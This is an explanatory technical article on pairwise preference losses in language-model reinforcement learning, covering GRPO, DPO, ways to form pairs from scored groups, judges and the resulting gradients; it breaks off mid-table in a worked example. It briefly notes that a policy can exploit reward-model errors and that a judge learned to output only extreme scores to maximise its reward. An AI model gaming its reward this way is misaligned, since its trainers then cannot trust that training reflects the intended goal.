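# Pairwise preference losses built from ranked groups of sampled outputs in reinforcement learning for language models

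## Sampled outputs, rewards and the two standard losses

Pairwise preference losses built from ranked groups are training objectives used in reinforcement learning for large language models. In this stage of training, a model generates text, receives a numerical score for it, and is updated so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In current practice, the model usually generates several complete texts, called outputs, for the same prompt. Ranking these outputs by score gives pairs of a better and a worse output, and a pairwise loss trains the model to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one.

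The approach combines two established methods: Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output's reward with the group's average, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. Both treat the language model as a probability distribution over texts.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each token can count as an action, or the whole output can count as a single action, with the prompt as its context. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong,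 Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the second setup, which suits comparisons between outputs because it gives each output a single probability.

That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02. An output of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $10^{-97}$ but a log-probability of −223, so only the logarithm is practical at realistic lengths. One pass of the model over the finished text yields this sum, which is differentiable in the parameters, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in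 *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The sum is therefore all that gradient-based training needs from the model itself.

### Rewards and the policy gradient

The score of an output is its reward, $R(x,y)$. When answers can be verified, a program can compute the reward by comparing final answers in mathematics or running tests in programming. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, awards 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. Its training problems all have whole-number answers so that parsing errors are rare. For tasks without such a test, trainers use a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. A reward model covers far more tasks, but a policy can learn to exploit its errors. *DAPO* gives this as its reason for using a rule instead.

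Training aims to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over prompts and over the outputs that the policy would write. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ most steeply. The formula weights this direction by the reward and averages over the policy's own outputs. A trainer can therefore estimate the average by sampling a few outputs from the policy, without the impossible task of summing over all possible texts. This estimator, known as REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

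The policy-gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose a grader awards 10 points for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one. Training then pushes strongly to make every sampled output more likely, and the one-point difference between right and wrong is small beside the variation from sample to sample. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the particular output. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's outputs is therefore zero. Under suitable conditions, as Gong and colleagues explain, the expected reward for the prompt is the baseline that gives the lowest variance. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training makes an output more or less likely.

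Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, which is unknown. In language-model training this network is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires substantial extra memory and computation. It must also predict a value at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

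*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaces the second network with repeated sampling. The trainer keeps a copy of the current model, the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and samples $G$ outputs from it for each prompt. These form a group of size $G$, and GRPO compares them only with one another. A checker or reward model scores them, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

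$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each incorrect output has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

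For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation of a group of $G$ outputs, $k of them correct, as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. A correct output therefore has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A single correct output in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, whereas in an evenly split group the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight outputs are correct, or all eight incorrect, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no reward signal.

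Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the values 1 and −1 used in *DAPO* lead to the same 1.73 and −0.58. This is convenient when reward scales differ between tasks, but it can exaggerate small differences between graded rewards. A group in which half the outputs score 0.50 and half score 0.51 produces advantages of −1 and 1, exactly as if half had failed and half had succeeded. For this reason, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and would use 0.75 and −0.25 in the group of eight. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) describe the problem with the division as too much credit for nearly indistinguishable outputs and too little for good outputs in groups with a wide spread.

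The mean has a small defect as a baseline because it includes the reward of the output being evaluated. Comparing each output's reward with the average reward of the other $G-1$ outputs fixes this but changes little. Bay and Yearick show that the two versions differ only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 here and can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

GRPO then assigns an output's advantage to every one of its tokens. If a correct solution with an advantage of 1.73 includes a clumsy detour, the tokens in the detour also get 1.73. The original objective also averages over the tokens within each output before averaging over outputs, so a token in a 1,000-token output counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token output with the same advantage.

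Generating text is expensive, and trainers often make several parameter updates from one batch of outputs. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. GRPO takes over PPO's correction for this, the probability ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

which starts at 1 and measures how far the probability of token $t$ in output $i$ has moved since sampling. Clipping limits the incentive to move it further. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$; for a token with a negative advantage, it vanishes once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had probability 0.5 at sampling stops receiving an upward push at 0.6, or a downward push at 0.4. Clipping is therefore not a hard wall. Updates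 driven by other tokens can still carry the probability past the limit, since all tokens share the same parameters.

The upper clipping limit is proportional to a token's old probability, so it is tight for rare tokens. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which gets no further upward push past 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can increase more. Clipping matters more when a trainer reuses a batch for more updates. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per round of sampling. *DeepSeekMath* makes only one, so the ratio is still exactly 1 when the gradient is computed and clipping has no effect.

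The last ingredient is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that is usually taken before reinforcement learning begins. It is distinct from the old policy, which the trainer refreshes at every round of sampling. The penalty estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With all the parts in place, GRPO computes one quantity for every token, averages it first over the tokens of each output, then over the outputs of the group and over prompts, and adjusts the policy to maximise the result. The quantity is

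$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\kappa\,D_{i,t}$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the estimated divergence at one token and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each token, $D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$, with $u$ the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. This quantity is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

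Practice on the penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\kappa$ to 0.04. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. In an ablation, *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found an average score of 60.24 with the penalty and 60.07 without it, along with slightly slower convergence. The difference in score is negligible, but it comes from one model and one training recipe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, keeps the penalty and corrects its estimate to account for samples coming from the old policy.

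In the original experiment, which sampled 64 outputs per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. GRPO became widely used after the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and it is now the usual starting point for new variants, including those that add pairwise losses.

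### The Bradley-Terry model and Direct Preference Optimization

GRPO measures an output against an average. The other tradition starts from judgements of the form "this output is better than that one". The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a score $s$ and makes the probability that one item beats another depend on the difference of their scores alone:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}=\sigma(s_a-s_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

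The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An item with score 2 beats an item with score 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. To fit the scores to observed comparisons, one minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual winner. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the item with score 2 won and 1.31 if it lost. Researchers commonly train reward models for human preferences with this loss, using a network to produce the scores.

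DPO applies it to the policy directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a familiar goal, to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that achieves this optimum has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output, which is out of reach. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

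$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the last term is the same for all outputs to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains as the score of an output is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, that is, its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the one in training gives the DPO loss for a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$:

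$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h^+-h^-)\big)$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the log-ratios of $y^+$ and $y^-$.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred output a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives −118 and −111. The log-ratios are now 2 and −1, a difference of 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55. The loss has fallen even though the policy still assigns the rejected output roughly a thousand times the probability of the preferred one. DPO scores each output by how much its log-probability has changed from the reference, so an output that was improbable from the start, perhaps only because it is long, does not begin at a disadvantage. The reference policy is part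 of every DPO score, while in GRPO it appears in a separate penalty that a trainer can switch off.

### From labelled pairs to the model's own outputs

The original form of DPO did no sampling during training. People compared pairs of outputs written by an earlier version of the model, and the policy learned from this fixed set of comparisons. This is simple and takes little compute, but the policy gradually moves away from the model that wrote the outputs, and the comparisons may end up covering texts that the policy would hardly ever produce.

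Later work took the pairs from fresh outputs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) samples several candidates from the current policy at each iteration and has another language model label the pairs, while the reference policy stays fixed. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of online training with training on stored outputs. In its online experiments, the policy attempts mathematics problems and a rule-based checker divides each group into correct and incorrect outputs. This requires no human labels and uses the same data as GRPO, a group of sampled outputs with a reward for each.

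The Bradley-Terry formula also means something different in this setting. With human labels, a probability of 0.73 can describe real disagreement among people. With a deterministic checker, there is no such disagreement, because a correct output beats an incorrect one every time. The logistic function is then mainly a convenient shape for a loss, and has to be justified by how well training works.

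In the group of eight with two correct outputs, GRPO computes eight advantages, but there are 2 × 6 = 12 ways to pair a correct output with an incorrect one. Yari and Koto (2026) argue more generally in *AMIR-GRPO* that GRPO discards information in the ranking by reducing a number of pairwise relations that grows with $G^2$ to only $G$ numbers. However, all twelve comparisons follow from the same eight rewards, so any benefit from adding them to training must come from how the loss uses them. A DPO-style loss depends on how far the policy has already separated the two outputs of a pair, while a GRPO advantage depends only on the rewards. It is not obvious in advance what a model gains from these comparisons beyond what each output's distance from the group mean already provides.

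## Turning a scored group into ordered pairs

To use a pairwise loss, the trainer first has to derive ordered pairs from the $G$ rewards of a group. Consider a group of four outputs, a, b, c and d, with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. They form six pairs, and because all four rewards differ, each pair has a preferred and a rejected output. With the preferred output first, the reward differences are 0.4 for (a, b), 0.7 for (a, c), 1.2 for (a, d), 0.3 for (b, c), 0.8 for (b, d) and 0.5 for (c, d). A group of $G$ outputs has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so a group of eight has 28 and a group of 64 has 2,016.

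### The reward margin

A difference of 0.3 may be too small to trust. AMIR-GRPO, the method of Yari and Koto, therefore forms a pair only when the difference exceeds a reward margin $\delta$:

$$S=\{(i,j):\ R_i-R_j>\delta\}$$

A margin of 0.35 excludes the pair (b, c) and leaves five pairs. Output a is preferred in three of them and d is rejected in three, while b and c are each preferred once and rejected once. Yari and Koto see this repetition as a benefit because a poor output serves as the negative example in several comparisons.

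A margin removes comparisons without sorting the outputs into grades. A margin of 0.45, for instance, also removes the pair (a, b). The loss then doesn't compare a with b or b with c, but it still ranks a above c.

The right margin depends on the reward's scale and components. Yari and Koto add up a correctness reward with weight 2.0, a format reward with weight 0.9, and a calibration reward with weight 1.0. The calibration reward measures how well the model's stated confidence matches the outcome. Two correct answers in the same format, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, earn calibration rewards of 0.99 and 0.75, so their total rewards differ by 0.24. A margin of 0.1 would make them a training pair that trains the model only on confidence, while a margin of 0.35 would leave them out.

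### Which pairs to keep

AMIR-GRPO keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds the margin, while other methods keep far fewer pairs. The table applies four common rules to the example. For the second rule, we assume that a checker accepts a and b and rejects c and d.

| Rule | Pairs kept | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair above a margin of 0.35 | (a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, d), (c, d) | The close comparison (b, c) |
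| Correct against incorrect | (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d) | Any order among correct outputs or among incorrect ones |
| Best against worst | (a, d) | Outputs b and c |
| One random pair | Any one of the six | The other five, for this update |

Pairing each correct output with each incorrect one gives $k(G-k)$ pairs when $k$ outputs are correct. In a group of eight, that is 16 pairs for an even split and seven when only one output is correct. The rule suits a checker that only marks outputs correct or incorrect, but trainers also use it with graded scores. In experiments on stored outputs, Leng and colleagues scored 16 candidates per prompt with a reward model, put the top eight in one set and the bottom eight in the other, and then discarded the scores. Every member of the first set counts as better than every member of the second, even though the eighth- and ninth-ranked outputs may be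 almost equal. The same problem appears in the example, where this rule keeps (b, c), the one pair that the margin removes.

DPO usually pairs the best output in a group with the worst, according to *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes comparing whole sets instead. This pair has the widest score gap, but using it alone ignores six outputs in a group of eight. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, 2026) shows that the best and worst outputs depend on the same set of candidates, so in general no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces these preferences exactly. The discrepancy matters less as the number of candidates grows.

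Drawing uniformly at random from the admissible pairs does not favor extremes. The expected loss equals the average over all admissible pairs, so every pair counts in the long run, though each update is noisier. Many other options fall between these. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven outputs per prompt: the lowest and highest scored, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. It trains a separate model on each of the 21 resulting types of pair.

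*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) provides some direct evidence that wide score gaps help. It compares training sets of 5,000 pairs each, with gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. Models trained on wider gaps did consistently better. The paper's explanation is that a language model assigned the scores, and its occasional mistakes rarely reverse a wide gap. This is plausible, but pairs with wide gaps also differ in content, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

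### Ties and groups without pairs

Two outputs with equal rewards form no pair, because neither is better. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the set of pairs $S$ is empty. GRPO gets no signal from these groups either, so switching to a pairwise loss does not help with prompts that the model always solves or never solves.

Groups whose outputs all receive the same reward are common. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of eight and found that such groups made up 43% to 47% of the total, depending on the training method. Early in training, most of them contained only wrong solutions, and later more of them contained only correct ones. The method keeps these groups and passes them to a language model judge, which reads two solutions at a time and names a winner or declares a tie. A tie counts as half a win. A Bradley-Terry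 fit then converts the results into one reward per output, and training continues with ordinary group-relative advantages.

This raised the average score on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.9. Comparing in pairs accounts for only part of the gain, since the average was 51.3 when the judge scored each solution separately and 53.5 with a full set of pairwise comparisons. The main judge also had 685 billion parameters, so the small model was learning from a much larger model's judgments.

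Pairwise judging and pairwise losses are independent choices. Zhou and colleagues compute rewards from pairwise comparisons, while AMIR-GRPO starts with rewards and uses them to form the pairs for its loss.

### Checkers, reward models and judges

A checker gives two grades, so its rankings have many ties and few mistakes. A reward model outputs a real number, so it rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. Without a margin, those answers become training pairs. One part of the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses questions with several valid answers to test whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct ones. A single margin can remove the spurious pairs and keep the real ones only if this holds.

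For reports, travel plans and other open-ended work, trainers often ask a language model to score each output against a list of criteria. As the policy improves, its outputs become more alike and the scores bunch together. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group whose scores all lie between 0.8 and 0.9. When they had the judge score the same outputs repeatedly, its scores varied about as much between rounds as between outputs, which means much of the ranking within such a group is noise.

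Language models seem better at comparing than at scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models ordered descriptions from a reinforcement-learning environment more accurately by comparing them than by scoring each one separately. The stronger judge gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when it ranked the descriptions directly.

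The drawback of comparison is the number of judge calls. Judging every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders, which Zhang and colleagues do to cancel its bias towards the first or second position. Several methods therefore compare only some pairs. Zhou and colleagues compare each new output with the current best, worst and median, which takes at most 18 calls for eight outputs instead of 28. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, run knockout tournaments. One knockout among eight outputs takes seven calls and settles 12 of the 28 pairs, assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Repeating the knockout with a new draw settles more pairs.

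After one epoch of training, three such tournaments (21 calls) led to a score of 52.28 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 46.25 for judging all 28 pairs. After the second epoch, three tournaments scored 47.81, all pairs 50.57, and four tournaments 55.04. The results support tournaments as a substitute that needs fewer calls, but because the scores varied so much between epochs, they provide little evidence about the best number of rounds.

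A judge can also be trained to rank the whole group at once, as in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), or to give separate scores that are good enough to compare. Song, Xie and colleagues take the second approach in *IRPO* (2026), short for Intergroup Relative Preference Optimization. They start from pairs of answers labelled by people. For each answer in a pair, the judge writes several critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. In the version that worked best, the judge receives a reward of 1 for each preferred-answer score that is above the rejected answer's median score, and −1 otherwise. It also receives 1 for each rejected-answer score that is below the preferred answer's median, and −1 otherwise. An earlier version gave larger rewards for larger gaps, and the judge learned to give only zeros and tens.

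After this training, a group of eight needs eight judge calls, while the pairwise judge matches each output against four others and needs 32. A policy trained with IRPO's scores reached 57.3% on MMLU-Pro and 43.3% on GPQA, two sets of difficult knowledge questions. The published figures for the pairwise judge are 56.4% and 41.0%, so IRPO's judge at least kept up, although the two were not run side by side. Scores on a short scale, however, bring back ties, which made up 7% to 17% of comparisons depending on the benchmark.

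### Using only the order of the rewards

Even when a reward model ranks outputs well, the distances between its scores may mean little, because its training data contain only preferences. Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS), which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, keeps the order and drops the distances. It replaces each reward with the share of the group that the output matches or beats, counting the output itself:

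$$B_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf 1[R_i\ge R_j]$$

In the example, this gives 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves advantages of 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. If the reward of d fell from −0.2 to −5, these numbers would stay the same. Under GRPO, the fall would lower the group mean to −0.775 and change c's advantage from negative to positive, although c is no better than before.

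Zhu and colleagues had another language model compare the trained model's text with text from the same model before reinforcement learning. Averaged over two models, it preferred the trained model's text 63% of the time with GPRS and 55% with GRPO in summarisation, and 65% and 56% in dialogue. GPRS's results also varied less with the size of the reward model. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the two methods performed about equally, at 47.4% for GPRS and 47.0% for GRPO. This would be expected if GPRS's benefit comes from ignoring unreliable distances between scores, since right-or-wrong rewards have none. If the reward model ranks the outputs in the wrong order, GPRS trains on that wrong order.

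### Several verifiers at once

Some tasks have many checks, such as the tests for a program or the separate requirements in an instruction. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. If the reward requires all tests to pass, all three programs tie at zero and there are no ordered pairs. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first program beats both others. But the second program passes a test that the first fails, and the tests don't establish whether passing test 3 matters more than passing tests 1 and 2.

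Pareto dominance avoids that decision. One output dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Here the first program dominates the third, and the second remains unranked. The POLPO method maximises the probability that all the dominance relations in a group hold at once. The relations can also serve as ordinary pairs for a DPO loss.

A small experiment shows why the choice of ranking can matter. A simple policy had to fill in the branches of a program that replaces multiples of two numbers with words, and 60 inputs served as checks. In every run, POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after roughly 100,000 samples. GRPO, with the share of passed checks as its reward, reached that level in only seven of 15 runs within 512,000 samples. For the divisors 3 and 11, GRPO's programs passed 98% of checks on average partway through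 training but almost never gave the correct output for 33, the first input divisible by both.

With language models the differences are smaller. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% with POLPO and 42.0% when the same loss used rankings by share of tests passed. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 67.9% and 67.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Plain DPO on the dominance pairs did worse than GRPO on MBPP (39.7% against 42.5% for the smaller model) but better on a test of instructions with up to five constraints (61.0% against 57.1%), where POLPO scored 61.3%. Good pairs evidently do not guarantee good results with every loss or task. When each output passes something that the others fail, no output dominates and the group yields no pairs.

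### When the ranking is wrong

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs it puts in the right order. Benchmarks typically measure this on texts from a range of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this accuracy can be misleading, because in training the reward model scores only outputs from the current policy.

Random scoring errors mostly reverse pairs that are close in quality. Suppose the four rewards in the example are the true qualities, and a reward model scores each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2. Without a margin, it reverses (b, c) about 14% of the time, (a, b) about 8% and (a, c) less than 1%. With a margin of 0.35, (b, c) enters training in the wrong order only about 1% of the time. However, the margin also excludes (a, b) in about 43% of cases, although the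 reward model orders that pair correctly 92% of the time.

Reward models sometimes misorder pairs by a wide gap. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model misordered 433 benchmark pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A margin large enough to filter out these errors would also remove most of the correct pairs. A variant trained on graded preferences made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5, though the smaller gap may partly reflect a narrower range of scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even helpful for policy-gradient training, which ranking accuracy does not take into account.

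### Luck in agent tasks

When the model calls external tools, a ranking can be wrong even if the grader works perfectly. One output may succeed because every tool responded, while an equally sensible one fails because a database was down. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied a remedy called paired rollouts. All outputs in a group face the same schedule of faults, so if a request to a tool fails for one output, the same request fails for the others. Each new group gets a new schedule.

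The study, registered in September 2026, trained a 2-billion-parameter model in a simulated back office with 13 tools. In one condition, a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. Each condition had three pairs of training runs comparing shared and independent schedules. All runs used groups of eight and GRPO-style advantages.

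Under tool faults, luck in the fault schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training and 44% to 53% at the end. Under grader errors with independent schedules, rewards were unequal in 56% of the groups in which every output was correct. A single wrongly failed output in such a group would produce seven false pairs. With shared schedules, all-correct groups always had equal rewards, because a grader error affected either every correct output in the group or none.

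Sharing schedules made comparisons cleaner but did not clearly speed up learning. The registered criterion required an average improvement of at least 0.03 in the success rate over the course of training, with a gain in every pair of runs. Under tool faults the average was 0.037, but one pair showed a tiny loss, and under grader errors the average was only 0.003. Final success under tool faults was higher with shared schedules, at 66.8% against 61.8%. The variance of the gradient was also lower at all eight checkpoints tested, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grader errors. Sharing does not always reduce this variance, however. Sakib constructs a simple case in which it makes rewards easier to compare but more than doubles the variance of the gradient.

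A group whose outputs all receive the same reward supplies no pairs for training. Shared schedules can also make such groups more common, because a severe schedule can make every output fail and a mild one can let every output succeed. Under tool faults, 52% to 54% of groups with shared schedules had uniform rewards, compared with about 13% of groups with independent schedules.

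## The pairwise loss, its gradient and its computation

Once a group has its pairs, the all-pairs loss applies the DPO formula to each of them and takes the average. Let $h_i$ be the log-ratio of output $i$, as in DPO. The loss for one group is

$$L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of pairs and the first index in each pair always belongs to the preferred output. The formula is the same whether the trainer selects the pairs with a reward margin, as in AMIR-GRPO, or matches every correct output with every incorrect one, as Leng and colleagues do. Yari and Koto take the average over all the pairs in a batch of prompts instead of within each group, which gives more influence to groups with many pairs.

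Averaging over all pairs was already common in reward model training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes batches of 64 prompts with four to nine ranked outputs each. Such a batch could hold up to 2,304 comparisons but at most 576 different texts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparisons from the same prompt are highly correlated, and a reward model overfits if they are scattered across the dataset. Trainers therefore usually keep them in one batch and average their losses. Because the pairs share texts, the gradient also takes much less computation than the number of pairs suggests.

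### The gradient of one pair

For a single pair, let $z=\beta(h_i-h_j)$, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-1$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$. Because the reference policy is frozen, the gradient of $h_i$ is just the gradient of the policy's log-probability for output $i$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{ij}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h_i-h_j)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big]$$

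Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The update therefore pushes the preferred output up and the rejected output down, and both pushes have the same strength, the pair weight

$$w_{ij}=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

The pair weight always lies between 0 and $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, it is 0.88 if the preferred output's log-ratio is 2 below the rejected one's, 0.5 if the two are equal, 0.12 if the preferred output's is 2 above, and 0.007 if it is 5 above. Pairs therefore count most when the preferred output has the lower log-ratio, even if the policy gives it the higher probability, and very little when its log-ratio is already far above the rejected output's.

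When training starts from the reference policy, all log-ratios are zero and the logistic factor that weights each pair's gradient is one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation of the DPO gradient. The weights differ between pairs only once the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simplified version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate. Without the weight, the gradient would keep pushing the two outputs apart at full strength, however far apart they already were.

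The weight also has the drawback that it measures disagreement between the ranking and the policy, whichever of the two is wrong. If a reward model reverses a pair that the policy orders correctly, that pair gets a large weight. The weight cannot exceed $\beta$, which limits how much a single reversed pair can dominate.

The weights depend on the current policy, so the most useful pairs change during training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scores each pair by comparing the strength of its gradient with the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly that gradient changes as the pair separates. Pairs that the policy gets badly wrong score highest because the curvature is close to zero for them, while it is largest for undecided pairs. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the order of the pairs by this score shifted substantially during training, so a selection of useful pairs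 made beforehand would go out of date.

### One coefficient per output

An output usually belongs to several pairs, and each pair contributes a multiple of the same vector, the gradient of that output's log-probability. Collecting these multiples gives one coefficient per output:

$$-\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{G}c_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{|S|}\Big(\sum_{j:(i,j)\in S}w_{ij}-\sum_{j:(j,i)\in S}w_{ji}\Big)$$

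The first sum is over the pairs in which output $i$ is preferred, and the second is over the pairs in which it is rejected. Like the advantage in the policy gradient, the coefficient multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability, so a positive coefficient makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The regrouping is older than language-model training. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) derives it for RankNet, which trains a model to rank web pages for a search query. Each pair pushes the more relevant page up and the less relevant page down with equal strength, and the pushes on each page add up to one number.

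Each pair adds its weight to one coefficient and subtracts it from another, so the coefficients of a group sum to zero. Burges, Ragno and Le compare the coefficients to forces on point masses in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. If the forces did not balance, the average score would drift up or down. In a language model, however, balanced coefficients do not keep the average log-probability constant, because the outputs' gradients differ in size and direction, and the outputs share parameters, so changing the log-probability of one also changes those of the others.

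### A worked example

In the group introduced earlier, outputs a, b, c and d have rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, and a margin of 0.35 leaves five pairs. Suppose that training has already changed the policy, and the log-ratios are now −1 for a, 1 for b, 0 for c and 0.5 for d. The best output has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, by a factor of about 2.7, while b has become more likely by the same factor. With $\beta=1$, the pairs have these weights:

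| Pair, preferred output first | Log-ratio difference | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | −2 | 0.881 |
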